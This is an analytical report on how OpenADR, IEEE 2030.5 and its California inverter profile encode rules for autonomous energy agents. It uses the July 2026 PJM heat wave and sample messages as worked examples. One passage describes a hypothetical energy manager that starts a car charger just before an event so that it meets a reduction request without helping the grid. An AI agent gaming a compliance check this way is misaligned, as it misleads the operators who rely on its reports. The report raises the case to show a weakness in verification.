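# Open energy communication protocols as rules of behaviour for autonomous agents

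## Energy agents, protocols and norms: the background

Open energy communication protocols are published specifications of the messages that grid operators, energy companies and electrical equipment exchange, and of how each party must handle them. Three prominent ones are OpenADR (Open Automated Demand Response), IEEE 2030.5 (a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) and OCPP (Open Charge Point Protocol). A utility can use them to send a price or a limit to thermostats, solar inverters, home batteries and car chargers, which then act without a person approving each action. A device or program that does this is an energy agent. Because the specifications set out what energy agents must, may and must not do, they offer a practical test of whether shared protocol rules could coordinate AI agents built by different parties with different aims.

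A heat wave in the eastern United States on 2 July 2026 shows what such messages are for. PJM Interconnection runs the grid there for 67 million people and has contracts that pay customers to cut their electricity use on request. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) gives the order in which PJM called on these customers. PJM notified those who need two hours to respond at 11:30 and those who need one hour at 12:30, so that both groups would start at 13:30. It notified customers able to respond within half an hour at 15:45 in the eastern zones and 16:45 in the western ones. At 17:36, PJM told every contracted customer in three zones, covering Baltimore, Washington and much of Virginia, to cut their use immediately. Load peaked at 162,713 megawatts (MW) at 17:55.

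A house in Baltimore might have a thermostat, a home battery and a car charger from three manufacturers, all enrolled in such a scheme. At 15:45 the house receives a message to use less electricity from 16:15 until 21:30. The thermostat should let the rooms warm by a degree or two, the battery should discharge, and the charger should wait until late evening. The manufacturers don't need to know about each other, provided that their products handle the message in compatible ways. Without a common protocol, somebody has to write separate software for each product. EDNA's *Demand Flexibility Protocols* (2026), a study for an intergovernmental platform on networked appliances under the International Energy Agency's 4E programme, cites a Dutch project which found that suppliers of home energy managers currently need to integrate between 10 and 25 protocols to achieve basic interoperability.

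### Why a grid needs flexible demand

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators must continuously match what customers draw. When load exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its nominal value, which is 60 hertz in North America. If it falls far enough, protective equipment disconnects whole districts to save the rest of the system. An operator short of power can raise supply or lower demand, and PJM did both on 2 July. According to AsiaOne's *Eastern US power grid operator orders emergency curbs* (2026), generation capacity dropped sharply and suddenly that evening, and PJM turned to expensive standby plants. No outages occurred. Wholesale prices in the worst-affected area passed $2,500 per megawatt-hour that week, compared with about $40 normally.

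Demand response means changing electricity use in response to a price, a request or a command from the grid side. Nordman, Parker and colleagues (2024) trace its history in *Transforming Demand Response using OpenADR 3.0*. Utilities began decades ago by directly switching customers' air conditioners and water heaters off and on, over radio or the power lines. Around 2000 they moved to events, which are messages giving a price, limit or instruction for a stated period, and left the choice of equipment to the customer. Nordman and colleagues see event programmes now giving way to prices that change through the day and to companies that manage many customers' devices at once.

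The amounts are large enough to matter. Companies in PJM's scheme had told it to expect reductions of about 6,113 MW on 2 July, though this was a forecast by interested parties, not a meter reading. PJM estimates that demand would have reached 168,158 MW without the reductions, which Micek (2026) reports as a record, breaking the one set in 2006. That estimate is also provisional, because it adds the demand response back to the measured load.

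Equipment on the customer's side can also supply power. A distributed energy resource, or DER, is a small generator, battery or controllable load connected near the customer. All three devices in the Baltimore house are DERs, but only the battery can send electricity back to the grid.

### From the grid operator to the device

A grid operator seldom deals with a thermostat directly. It usually works through an aggregator, a company that manages many customers' devices and deals with the utility or market on their behalf. In PJM's territory, aggregators are called curtailment service providers. They enrol and pay the customers, and PJM holds them fully responsible for delivering the promised reduction. An aggregator that runs many small devices as though they were one power station operates a "virtual power plant". In Australia, one virtual power plant coordinated more than 7,000 home batteries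 during a heatwave peak, the biggest deployment of its kind to date (Parkinson, 2026, *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak*).

In the fullest version of the chain, the grid operator signals to the aggregator, the aggregator to a home energy manager (software on a box in the house or on a remote server), and the home energy manager to the device. Each of the four has its own aims and information. The operator wants a secure system and knows the state of the network. The aggregator wants to earn money from its contracts and knows its whole portfolio. The home energy manager is meant to keep the home comfortable and the bill low, and has data on the rooms, the solar panels and the meter. The device must provide its basic service safely, and only it has direct readings of its own condition.

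These differences cause trouble even when everybody behaves sensibly. EDNA describes an aggregator that orders a house to shed 2 kilowatts (kW) when the house has already cooled itself in advance and has no load left to shed. In another case, a home energy manager moves load to a cheaper hour when the local network is congested. An aggregator may also drain a battery to fulfil a grid contract when the household would have benefited more from keeping the charge. No party has broken a rule in any of these cases. They are examples of the general problem with agents that have different owners, and a protocol can help only if it carries the missing information or settles whose instruction comes first.

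German rules for large household loads use a shorter chain of control. The local network operator sends a limit to a gateway at the smart meter, which passes a command to the heat pump or charger, bypassing any home energy manager. This gives the operator more certainty but leaves the household with less choice.

### Norms, and the words that express them

A norm is a rule about what an agent must do, may do or must not do. An encoded norm is one that the authors of a protocol have written into its message formats, required behaviours or default settings. The required behaviours are the easiest to spot, because they come as sentences with particular verbs. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, fixed the meaning of those verbs for the documents that define the internet, and energy standards use much the same vocabulary:

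- SHALL, or equally MUST, marks "an absolute requirement of the specification". With NOT added, it marks an absolute prohibition.
- SHOULD marks a recommendation. An implementer may have valid reasons to depart from it in particular circumstances, but has to understand and weigh the consequences first.
- MAY marks something truly optional, which one vendor can include and another leave out.

An invented specification for the car charger could use all three terms. The charger SHALL stop drawing power when it receives a limit of zero. It SHOULD wait for a random interval before restarting, so that the chargers on a street don't all switch on together. It MAY show the driver why charging has stopped. A charger that ignores the limit could not conform to this specification, but one that restarts immediately still could if its maker had a good reason.

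Bradner attaches an obligation to this permission. A product without the optional feature must still be able to work with one that has it, and vice versa, except for the feature itself, so makers have to accommodate each other's choices. Bradner also advises using MUST only where products need it to work together or where it limits harmful behaviour, and never merely to impose a method. An energy protocol that followed this advice would define what "limit: 2 kW" means and leave open how the house meets it.

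These verbs are instructions to the engineers who build a product, whose code may or may not carry them out. How binding they are also depends on the status of the document they appear in. A SHALL in a voluntary standard binds only those who claim to follow the standard, until a law, a tariff or a contract makes it compulsory.

A message format can impose a norm without stating it explicitly. AS/NZS 4755, an Australian and New Zealand standard for air conditioners, water heaters and pool pumps, defines a handful of commands, including one for minimum load and others for 50% and 75% of normal load. Because messages travel only to the appliance, it has no means of refusing, reporting that it cannot comply or confirming that it did, even without a rule that "the appliance SHALL NOT object".

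### Two ways to make a norm hold

Regimentation means making it impossible to violate a norm within the system. French water heaters are an example. About 11 million French households have off-peak tariffs, mainly so that their water heaters run when the grid has spare power. In the older version of the system, which EDNA describes, a 175-hertz signal sent along the power lines triggers relays at fixed times, and a heater cannot draw current while its relay is open. The system needs no inspections or fines, but it cannot respond to conditions on the day or confirm what happened. EDNA also counts the lack of a consumer override among its faults.

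Enforcement by sanction detects and penalises violations rather than preventing them. PJM's programme works this way. Joining is voluntary, but *DR Nonperformance Penalties* (2026), by Monitoring Analytics, the firm that monitors PJM's market, holds that a resource that joins must perform whenever PJM calls. Meters show afterwards whether it did. The penalty has been the weak point. From the delivery year that began in 2024, PJM could call on participating customers without triggering the formal assessment that leads to fines. PJM's *Load Management and PRD Event Performance* (2025) reports that it called on them six times in the summer of 2025, for about 30 hours in all, and that performance averaged 67%, against 103% in the preceding tests.

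PJM suspected that its incentives were too weak. Langbein (2026), in *Load Management and PRD performance proposed solution*, adds that performance in large events had historically been very good. But the number of calls was also unusually high that year, and a test is easier to perform well in than a series of hot afternoons, so the figures cannot show how much of the shortfall was due to the missing fine. PJM proposed new penalties, and the federal regulator accepted its rule change with effect from 27 June 2026.

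### Three layers of control

Messages differ in how much they leave the receiver to decide. EDNA sorts them into three layers, which the rest of this report uses as a common scale.

A layer 1 message is a market signal. It carries a price, a tariff, the carbon intensity of the supply or the state of the grid, for instance "electricity costs 60 cents per kilowatt-hour from 17:00 to 21:00". The receiver decides how to respond, and may do nothing if the household is willing to pay.

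At layer 2 the message is a service instruction, such as "shed 2 kW". The sender specifies the result and leaves the method to the receiver. In the Baltimore house, the home energy manager could discharge the battery, pause the charger or combine the two.

A layer 3 message is a device command, such as "set the compressor to 50%". The sender has made the decision, and the device checks that the command is safe before carrying it out.

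A price imposes no duty to change consumption, a service instruction is a request for a result, and a device command is a request for a particular act. The boundaries are not always sharp. "Shift water heating to off-peak hours" is a service instruction (layer 2), but it becomes a device command (layer 3) once somebody translates it into "heat to 65°C now, then idle until 06:00".

EDNA proposes that governments standardise layer 1 first. A price is a short series of numbers that is hard to misread, and it leaves the decision with the party that has the best information about the house. If prices arrive a day ahead, a thermostat can cool the rooms before the expensive hours, whereas half an hour's notice leaves little time for this. Device commands have more predictable effects but are easier to get wrong, since a device will carry out a bad command. For example, one manufacturer may take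 "standby" to mean disconnecting from the grid, while another takes it to mean staying connected at zero watts.

The weakness of prices is that nobody can be sure of the response. EDNA rates this as a minor failure, in which some flexibility goes unused but no harm follows. That seems right under ordinary conditions, but it seems to understate the risk at 17:36 on 2 July, when PJM needed reductions immediately. EDNA itself includes emergency instructions at layer 2 and accepts that a low price can overload a local network if many devices respond to it together.

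The three protocols occupy different parts of this scheme:

| Protocol | Parties it connects | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenADR 3 | Grid operator or aggregator with home energy manager or device | Mainly 1 and 2 |
| IEEE 2030.5 | Grid operator or aggregator with device, mostly solar and battery inverters | All three, with most detail at 3 |
| OCPP | Charging operator's management system, or a home energy manager, with charging station | Mainly 3 |

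These are typical roles rather than hard limits. It is unclear how far down the chain OpenADR reaches in practice. EDNA's study describes British deployments that send OpenADR signals directly to devices, but elsewhere treats that arrangement as not yet demonstrated.

### Many energy agents are not AI

Energy agents may use AI, for example to forecast prices and schedule a battery's use for the day, but many follow fixed rules. A French relay closes when its signal arrives. A basic home battery charges when the panels produce more than the house uses, and discharges when they produce less.

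Simple rules can achieve a good deal. Most Australian home batteries run outside any virtual power plant, in what Daniel Westerman, head of the country's energy market operator, calls "passive mode". Renew Economy reports that they were doing so on 27 January 2026, when demand in the state of Victoria broke a 17-year-old record. Over the first quarter of 2026, households with batteries drew on average nearly a kilowatt less from the grid during the evening peak. Westerman's figures, also in Renew Economy, imply a total of almost 600 MW from 600,000 homes, with no aggregator directing most of the batteries. This worked because households benefited from using their own stored solar power after dark, which happened to be when the grid needed relief.

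Protocols matter most where the two interests diverge, and there the kind of agent matters too. Unlike a relay, software that plans ahead to lower its owner's bill has a goal and can choose between actions, and it may respond to a price or a limit in ways that the protocol's designers never considered.

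## What OpenADR requires and what it leaves open

OpenADR grew out of the Californian electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. In 2002 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory began state-funded work on a standard way to send prices and requests for load reductions to buildings and factories. *Open Automated Demand Response Communications Specification (Version 1.0)*, by Piette, Ghatikar and colleagues, set out the first version in 2009. Engineers would program control systems in advance to respond to a signal "with no manual intervention". This version also let customers opt out of an event.

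Version 2.0b followed in the early 2010s under the OpenADR Alliance, a non-profit association whose members have traditionally been utilities and makers of control equipment. Nordman and colleagues call it the most widely used protocol for demand response, but say it is complex to understand and implement. The Alliance therefore rebuilt the protocol and released version 3.0 in late 2023. The OpenADR Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) dates the current version, 3.1.0, to August 2025. Version 2.0b remains in use, and the Alliance does not intend version 3 to replace it.

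The two versions differ most in how much of the message exchange they prescribe. Version 2.0b sets a sequence of messages and replies that every product must follow. *From 2.0 to 3.0* (OpenADR Alliance, 2023) explains that the server in version 3 only posts information, and separate software on either side decides what to do with it. *Intro to OpenADR 3* (Bienert, Sandoval and Nordman, 2025) describes the server as a storehouse with "no logic". Messages are also much shorter in version 3 because it uses JSON, a plain text format common on the web, instead of the wordier XML. Version 3.1 adds a compact format for lists of prices and another way to notify devices of changes.

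### One exchange in version 3

OpenADR's name for the server that publishes events is the virtual top node (VTN), and the client that receives them is the virtual end node (VEN). For the house in Baltimore, the aggregator would run the VTN and the home energy manager would act as the VEN. An exchange between them has five steps:

1. The aggregator's software creates a program on the VTN. A program is the standing description of a scheme, such as summer load reductions. It needs a name and may link to a fuller description of the terms.
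2. The household enrols. Juszczak, in *Deep Dive into OpenADR 3.0*, points out that enrolment still happens outside the protocol, and that the parties also have to communicate the program's definition by other means.
3. The aggregator's software creates an event under the program.
4. The VEN collects the event, either by checking the VTN regularly or after a notification.
5. The VEN decides what the battery, thermostat and charger should do. If the event asks for a report, the VEN writes one to the VTN.

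An event asking the house to use 2 kW less from 16:15 to 21:30 on 2 July could look like this in version 3.1:

```json
{
  "programID": "summer-load-reduction",
  "eventName": "hot afternoon, 2 July",
  "priority": 1,
  "targets": ["baltimore-homes"],
  "payloadDescriptors": [{
    "objectType": "EVENT_PAYLOAD_DESCRIPTOR",
    "payloadType": "DISPATCH_SETPOINT_RELATIVE",
    "units": "KW"
  }],
  "reportDescriptors": [{
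    "payloadType": "USAGE",
    "units": "KWH"
  }],
  "intervalPeriod": {
    "start": "2026-07-02T16:15:00-04:00",
    "duration": "PT5H15M"
  },
  "intervals": [{
    "id": 0,
    "payloads": [{
      "type": "DISPATCH_SETPOINT_RELATIVE",
      "values": [-2]
    }]
  }]
}
```

An interval is a stretch of time, and its payload is the price, limit or instruction that applies during it. This event has a single interval, but an event that gives hourly prices for a day could have 24.

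| Field | What it asks of the VEN |
|---|---|
| programID | Apply the terms of this program |
| eventName | Nothing; it is a label for people |
| priority | Rank this event against others (a lower number means a higher priority) |
| targets | Work out which of its devices belong to the named group |
| payloadDescriptors | Read the value in kilowatts |
| reportDescriptors | Report electricity use; by default once, after the last interval, with separate figures for each device |
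| intervalPeriod | Start at 16:15 and continue for 5 hours and 15 minutes |
| intervals | Draw 2 kW less than the current level, by whatever means it chooses |

Most OpenADR events are requests rather than obligations. The definitive text of version 3 is the OpenADR Alliance's *OpenADR 3 API*, a file that both people and software can read. It describes an event as a way "to communicate a Demand Response request", and its definition of an event contains neither a MUST nor a SHALL. The only required field is the program number, so an event with no start time and no payload would still be valid.

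The file is much stricter about who may write what. Only the aggregator's software may create, change or delete an event, and only a VEN may write a report. Every request to the VTN carries an access token, and the VTN rejects any request that the token does not permit. This is regimentation, because the household's software cannot cancel an event even if doing so would save money. The household has weaker protection against the aggregator, which runs the server and could alter the records on it.

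### Opting out

A household may have good reasons to refuse an event, for example because someone is ill or the car has to be full by 19:00. Version 2.0b has a separate service for this. The IEC's *Systems interface between customer energy management system and the power management system* (2018), the international standard based on 2.0b, includes messages for creating and cancelling an opt-out and a table of conformance rules for them. In the OpenADR Alliance's *OpenADR 2.0 Demand Response Program Implementation Guide* (2014), a VEN can use the service to opt in or out of a particular event, or to send a schedule of times when its equipment will be unavailable.

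Version 3 handles refusals through reports instead. Juszczak explains that a program or event can require the VEN to forecast, before the event starts, how much load it can shed. A forecast can be more useful than a yes or no. The house in EDNA's example, which has already cooled itself and has nothing left to shed, could forecast zero, giving the aggregator time to turn to other houses.

However, this works only if the program asks for such a report. A certified 2.0b product has to implement every function, so the aggregator can count on a common form of refusal. In version 3, the designer of each program decides whether to set a form for refusals and what it is. A VEN can write a report that nobody requested, but the aggregator's software may never process it.

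Neither version settles whether the household is entitled to refuse. SMUD's *OpenADR Implementation Design Guide* (2023), which the public utility in Sacramento, California, wrote for 2.0b, leaves it to "business rules" whether a VEN must opt in, whether it may later opt out, and whether it may then opt in again. OpenADR therefore gives the VEN a way to refuse, with the consequences set by contract, whereas appliances under the Australian standard AS/NZS 4755 cannot reply at all.

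### When events overlap

Suppose PJM needs immediate reductions at 17:36, while the first event is still running. The aggregator sends the house a second event, with priority 0, asking it to stop all flexible load for half an hour. According to the OpenADR Alliance's *OpenADR 3 for DER Grid Code Management and Building Operating Envelopes* (2025), the protocol allows overlapping events but has no built-in rule for resolving conflicts between them.

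The Alliance advises senders to avoid overlapping events if possible and otherwise to use the priority field. The VEN "should be configured" to follow the event with the highest priority and then return to the earlier one. OpenADR does not automate any of this, so the VEN's own software has to record that it suspended the first event and reinstate it at 18:06.

A VEN whose programmers took a different view might treat the second event as replacing the first. At 18:06 it would return to normal use and start charging the car, eleven minutes after the day's peak. Both VENs would have received valid messages and processed them without an error. Even for the VEN that resumes the first event, the correct behaviour is unclear, because it has to draw 2 kW less than the current level, which is now close to zero.

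The priority field is optional, so a VEN may have to compare an event of priority 1 with an event that has none. The Alliance's paper recommends 1 as the highest priority in one passage but gives an emergency event priority 0 in another. It also suggests that VENs recognise emergencies by an "eventType" field, which version 3.1.0 does not define for events. These are small slips, but programmers who rely on the paper could easily build VENs that behave differently from one another in an emergency.

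Conflicts between senders are harder to resolve. A network operator protecting a local transformer and an aggregator selling reductions to PJM could both send events to the same house. Each would set its own priorities and could mark every event 0 at no disadvantage to itself. The Alliance's paper avoids the problem by assuming that each site's energy manager deals with a single service provider. It also recommends that sites not enrol equipment in incompatible programs, and that the VEN follow a fixed order, with safety ahead of price, when priorities are equal. This advice is sensible for a household with one aggregator, but it offers little help when independent parties disagree about whose need is more urgent, which is the harder case for any rule meant to coordinate agents with different owners.

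IEEE 2030.5 includes rules for overlapping commands in the standard itself, and the Alliance encourages OpenADR programmers to copy them.

### Checking whether the load fell

After 21:30 the VEN reports how much electricity the house used. Suppose it used 6 kilowatt-hours over the whole event, an average of about 1.1 kW. That could be a cut of 2 kW or no cut at all, depending on what the house would have used otherwise. To estimate the cut, the aggregator needs a baseline, an estimate of normal use. Nordman and colleagues note that evaluators usually compare days with events to days without them. OpenADR does not prescribe a baseline, and the Alliance's 2025 paper leaves verification to "program rules and not protocol rules".

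The report also comes from the VEN whose performance is being assessed. The VEN can attach an accuracy figure for its data and a confidence score from 0 to 100, but it supplies both itself. An aggregator that wants independent evidence has to get it from a meter it trusts, as PJM does.

An energy manager that plans ahead could take advantage of this. Suppose it learns at 15:45 that from 16:15 it should draw 2 kW less than the current level. It starts the car charger at 16:10 and stops it again at 16:15. The house has complied with the event, but the grid has gained nothing. A baseline taken from earlier days would prevent this trick, but the aggregator has to think of it and write it into the program's terms. Software with fixed rules would be unlikely to find the loophole, but software that searches for the cheapest way to satisfy a request might well find it, even if nobody intended it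 to cheat.

### Where the meaning of a message comes from

OpenADR 3 consists of three documents with different authority. The OpenADR Alliance's *OpenADR 3 Introduction and Certification Program* gives the first, the API file, precedence over everything else. The second, the Definitions, presents the same data model more readably, adds a vocabulary of standard terms such as PRICE, and includes MUST statements. The third, the User Guide, shows how to run common kinds of program, from load reductions to continuous pricing, but the Alliance calls its examples "not prescriptive or normative".

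Bienert and colleagues distinguish between protocol and content. The API file defines the protocol, or the form an event takes, and the vocabulary in the Definitions covers the content, or how to interpret the event's values. The form is compulsory, but the API file lets companies replace the standard terms with "privately defined strings", so two companies can both follow version 3 and still fail to understand each other's events.

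Much of the shared meaning depends on the User Guide. Nordman and colleagues list its examples as one way version 3 helps products work together, because programmers can model their code on them. This may well succeed where all programmers copy the same example, but they are not required to do so. The Alliance's certification profiles narrow the choices for some uses, including pricing.

### The argument over loose rules

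The Alliance presents much of this openness as a matter of principle. Its 2025 paper describes OpenADR's main philosophy as "the customer should remain in control" while the utility influences them through motivation. A utility might ask for 20% less solar output and leave the aggregator to choose the inverters. This clearly separates the utility's responsibility from the customer's equipment, which should reduce complaints and the utility's liability. The openness also has a practical reason, since version 2.0b suited large computer systems, whereas the Alliance expects more and more VENs to sit inside individual appliances that need only a few functions.

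Critics reply that every gap in the text becomes work for someone else. Sweden offers a good test, because its grid companies want to use version 3 for a single, fairly simple purpose. Some customers, often operators of car chargers, have a conditional connection, which means that they accept limits on their power when the local network is short of capacity. Energiföretagen Sverige's *Supplement to industry recommendation Conditional grid connections* (2025), from the country's energy industry association, reports that two companies had already designed their events differently:

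| | E.ON | Ellevio |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Next quarter-hour | Immediately |
| Duration | 15 minutes | Typically 20 minutes |
| Instruction | Maximum power in kW | "Curtail" or "Restore" |
| Size of the limit | In the event | Already known to the VEN |
| If the problem persists | Further limit events | Another "Curtail" |
| Reply from the VEN | Acknowledgement of the limit | "Executed" or "Not executed" |
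| Live meter readings | Required | Not required |

E.ON's events contain numbers and Ellevio's contain words, so a VEN built for one company's events cannot interpret the other's. A charging company with sites in both areas has to program for both, although the association considers either design adequate for the general purpose. Ellevio sends its words under the standard term SIMPLE, while Bienert and colleagues use the number 1 for that term in their example. The API file accepts both numbers and words.

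In both designs, a limit expires unless the grid company renews it, so if the connection fails, the chargers could return to full power while the network is still overloaded. The association suggests sending regular "heartbeat" events, and each VEN replies that it is online. This too is a local addition, with a payload type called HEARTBEAT and a reply time that each grid company sets.

New versions can also conflict with local agreements. Ellevio marks an immediate start with an all-zero date, but version 3.1.0, published four months after the guidance, uses 1 January of the year 1. The association's sample messages identify each target by a type and a value, but in version 3.1.0 a target is a single piece of text. A company that follows the association's advice to use the newest version will have to revise its software and the samples.

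The association attributes part of the difficulty to the standard. It finds version 2.0b stricter, and thinks the "looser specification of 3.0" makes common ground between grid companies "even more essential". It also sees advantages in moving to 3.0, because 2.0b relies on centrally issued security certificates that are cumbersome to maintain. However, 2.0b's more predictable procedures can make it easier to register a new customer.

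A stricter standard would not remove the need for local rules, however. SMUD's guide is for version 2.0b and assumes certified products on both sides, yet it runs to more than 70 pages, over 30 of them sample messages. It prescribes how to name events, groups and devices, and adds custom signals such as "x-ELECTRICITY_PRICE_TOU" for time-of-use prices. SMUD also devised its own grouping method, in which each device can belong to only one group and all devices in a group must be of the same type. An aggregator that wants to work with SMUD has to build all this on top of the standard.

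Similar complaints predate version 3. The Alliance's 2014 guide says OpenADR 2.0 leaves so much optional that setting it up is "not a plug-n-play experience", and that utilities must specify the signals, reports and targets for each program. It adds that there is no standard program, since each tends to be designed around its region's structure and regulations. In Japan, a draft revision of *OpenADR 機器別実装ノート*, the device-by-device implementation notes from the economy ministry (METI), sets out typical uses of 2.0b for each kind of equipment. Shuli Goodman, then head of the open-source energy group LF Energy, complained in 2020, in remarks quoted by the Linux Foundation, that utilities had all "implemented their own versions" of OpenADR and were building up technical debt.

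Some of these local rules are unavoidable, because SMUD needs terms for its own tariffs and groups that no global standard could supply. The Swedish case is harder to defend, because two companies with nearly the same need chose incompatible ways to express it. A stricter specification could have prevented that by defining one way to state a power limit.

The Alliance's appeal to customer control does not answer this criticism. It justifies letting customers choose their response, since they know what the house or the charging station can spare. But the meaning of the request should not be left open as well, because customers gain no freedom from having to decode two versions of it. A specification could define "maximum 40 kW" exactly and still let the customer decide whether to comply. That would also fit Bradner's advice to reserve MUST for what products need in order to work together.

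The customer does not always remain in control. A Swedish charging company makes its choice when it signs the connection agreement, and after that, complying with a limit is a condition of its supply. The Alliance proposes using OpenADR for California's rules on solar inverters, where compliance is compulsory. To disconnect an inverter, it recommends requesting zero output rather than sending a command to disconnect, which makes little difference to the owner. The same event can be optional in one program and compulsory in another, and a VEN can tell which only from terms the parties have agreed elsewhere. A person can read those terms when enrolling, but software that has to weigh a request against other goals needs them in a form it can use, and version 3.1 allows a program's description to contain only a name.

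Regional agreements can settle some of what OpenADR leaves open. In the Netherlands, ElaadNL, the grid operators' innovation centre, has worked with charging companies on a shared specification for managing peak load with OpenADR 3.0. Britain's network companies are defining common program parameters for their market. Energiföretagen Sverige expects further agreement to be difficult in Sweden, because the grid companies' commercial and operational needs differ. A manufacturer that sells chargers in all three countries will still have to implement several sets of rules, though fewer than if every utility wrote its own.

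## What IEEE 2030.5 and its inverter profile require

Unlike OpenADR, IEEE 2030.5 and its inverter profile include rules for overlapping events. They also specify how often a device must check for new instructions and what it must do when its connection fails. The standard began as Smart Energy Profile 2.0, a specification for equipment on a home network. *The IEEE 2030.5 Ecosystem* (2026), a notice from the IEEE Standards Association, dates the first IEEE version to 2013. Server addresses in sample messages still begin with "/sep2/", and the event rules still refer to the "HAN", or home area network, although utilities now use those rules for solar inverters across a whole region.

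The full standard is too broad for that job. It groups its features into function sets, such as pricing, metering, text messages and DER control. The OpenADR Alliance counts 30 function sets, and California's inverter requirements involve 18 of them. If each manufacturer chose its own function sets, two products could both follow the standard and still be unable to exchange a power limit.

California's large utilities therefore set up a group to write a profile, a document that narrows the standard to a defined, testable subset. The Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group (2018) published version 2.1 of the Common Smart Inverter Profile (CSIP) in March 2018 to meet the communication requirements of Rule 21, the state's terms for connecting inverters. One of its guiding principles is to "eliminate optionality", nearly the opposite of OpenADR 3's approach. A table of ten required functions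 shows whether the utility's server, an aggregator and a device MUST or MAY support each one, and 27 of the 30 entries are MUST. Two of the three exceptions favour the utility, because devices and aggregators MUST be able to send meter readings and replies to events, but the server MAY lack the functions for receiving them.

CSIP covers only the link between the utility and its first point of contact, which may be an inverter, a site's energy manager or an aggregator. Any protocol may be used beyond that point. But an aggregator has much less freedom under CSIP than under OpenADR. OpenADR Alliance's *OpenADR 2.0b Profile Specification Distributed Energy Resources (DER)* (2019) describes CSIP's arrangement as "pass-through" aggregation, in which the utility chooses settings for each inverter and the aggregator must deliver them. In the "smart" aggregation that OpenADR assumes, the aggregator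 receives a request and chooses which devices will meet it.

### Programs, controls and defaults

CSIP builds its instructions from four elements:

- A DERProgram is the channel through which a utility controls one group of devices. It holds the group's events and default settings.
- Primacy is a number that ranks a program against others. A lower number means a higher priority.
- A DERControl is an event with a start time, a duration and one or more values, such as a limit on output.
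- A DefaultDERControl holds the values that apply whenever no event is active for the same setting.

Groups usually follow the layout of the grid. An inverter might belong to groups for the whole utility system, its substation, its feeder (the line that serves a district) and its connection point, each with a separate program. The working group expects local programs to outrank wider ones in most cases, because a local line can be overloaded when the system as a whole is not. In its sample messages, the system program has primacy 89 and the connection point program has primacy 83. A utility can also group inverters by other criteria, such as manufacturer.

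An event that limits a 10 kW inverter to 1.5 kW from 13:00 to 14:00 on 1 July 2026, California time, could look like this:

```xml
<DERControl href="/sep2/feeder-7/derp/1/derc/1"
            replyTo="/sep2/rsps/1/rsp" responseRequired="03">
  <mRID>D0000002</mRID>
  <description>Feeder limit, 13:00 to 14:00</description>
  <creationTime>1782921600</creationTime>
  <EventStatus>
    <currentStatus>0</currentStatus>
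    <dateTime>1782921600</dateTime>
    <potentiallySuperseded>false</potentiallySuperseded>
  </EventStatus>
  <interval>
    <duration>3600</duration>
    <start>1782936000</start>
  </interval>
  <DERControlBase>
    <opModMaxLimW>1500</opModMaxLimW>
  </DERControlBase>
</DERControl>
```

The long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, and the duration is also in seconds. The limit is in hundredths of a percent of the inverter's capacity, so 1500 means 15%, or 1.5 kW. Unlike an OpenADR event, this one has no priority field. Its rank comes from the program that contains it, so a utility can mark a single event as urgent only by changing the rank of the whole program or using a different program.

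A control can also be a curve, which gives the inverter a rule to apply to conditions it measures itself. One of CSIP's sample curves sets reactive power, the part of an inverter's output that raises or lowers local voltage without delivering net energy. The inverter neither supplies nor absorbs reactive power while the voltage is between 93% and 107% of normal. Above 107%, it absorbs reactive power along a straight line that reaches 60% of a reference value at 110% voltage. The utility sends the curve once, and the inverter responds to each change in voltage without a further message. This is useful for governing an autonomous device because the rule covers situations the utility doesn't yet know about.

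### Deadlines and capacities

CSIP attaches numbers to many obligations:

| Obligation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A directly connected client checks for new events and defaults | Every 10 minutes |
| Devices and aggregators send readings of power, voltage and frequency | Every 5 minutes |
| A site's energy manager or separate control unit passes a control to the device | Within 10 minutes |
| An aggregator passes a control to its devices | Within 15 minutes |
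| Storage for scheduled events | At least 24 for each device |
| Groups for each device | From 1 to 15 |

A utility's handbook or contract can change the first two figures. Directly connected clients start every exchange, so households don't have to open their home networks to incoming messages. Aggregators instead subscribe to the server's lists and receive a notification when something changes.

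These deadlines suit planned limits better than emergencies. Suppose a utility had posted a control at 17:36 on 2 July, when PJM called for immediate reductions. A site's energy manager might not have found it until 17:46, and could then have taken until 17:56 to pass it to the inverter. Both steps would have met their deadlines, but the control would have arrived a minute after the day's load peaked. The working group did not intend the profile for "explicit real-time control". A utility can avoid the delay by sending events in advance, since a device with space for 24 events can hold a day's hourly schedule.

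Access to the server works by regimentation. Each client needs a digital certificate, which it may receive only after conformance testing, and the server must keep a list of authorised clients. Each aggregator sees only its own devices. A certified inverter can still exceed a limit, because its own software has to carry out the control.

### When the connection fails

A device that loses its connection SHALL complete any scheduled event and then revert to its default settings, or to other settings that the site host, a tariff or a contract determines. If the connection fails at 13:10 during the event above, the inverter holds the 1.5 kW limit until 14:00 and then applies its default. It does this even if the utility cancels the event at 13:20, because the cancellation cannot reach it.

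How safe this is depends on the default limit. If the default is 10 kW, a disconnected inverter returns to full output at 14:00 even if the feeder is still overloaded, much as chargers would under the two Swedish designs for OpenADR. The utility could instead set the default to 1.5 kW and send events that permit up to 10 kW when the feeder has room. A disconnected inverter would then fall back to 1.5 kW, but households could sell less electricity if their router broke on a sunny day.

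The two protocols also differ in how a client must treat an event that disappears from the server's list. Under the IEEE rules, the client SHALL NOT assume that the utility has cancelled the event, whereas in OpenADR 2.0b a missing event counts as cancelled. If a faulty server sent out an empty list, IEEE 2030.5 devices would keep to their limits and OpenADR 2.0b clients would drop them.

CSIP is less clear about which default applies. The main text lists the tariff, the utility's handbook and the last DefaultDERControl as sources, but the summary of requirements in the appendix omits the DefaultDERControl. A programmer who worked from the appendix could build an inverter that ignored a newer default from the utility and returned to the one in the handbook.

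### Two limits on one inverter

IEEE 2030.5 is most specific about conflicts between events. For example, a 10 kW inverter might serve a house that uses no power during the day, so its output equals its export. The utility's system-wide program limits it to 5 kW from 12:00 to 15:00. The feeder program, which has higher priority, limits it to 1.5 kW from 13:00 to 14:00. Both programs default to 10 kW. Most people would probably expect limits of 5, 1.5 and 5 kW in the three hours.

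IEEE's *Common application functionality*, a clause of the standard's 2018 edition, gives the rules for resolving the conflict, and CSIP illustrates them with diagrams of a nearly identical case. The two events conflict because they set the same control. If one set a power limit and the other a voltage curve, the inverter would apply both. The feeder event takes precedence because its program has the lower primacy number. How the inverter then handles the system event depends on when it receives the feeder event.

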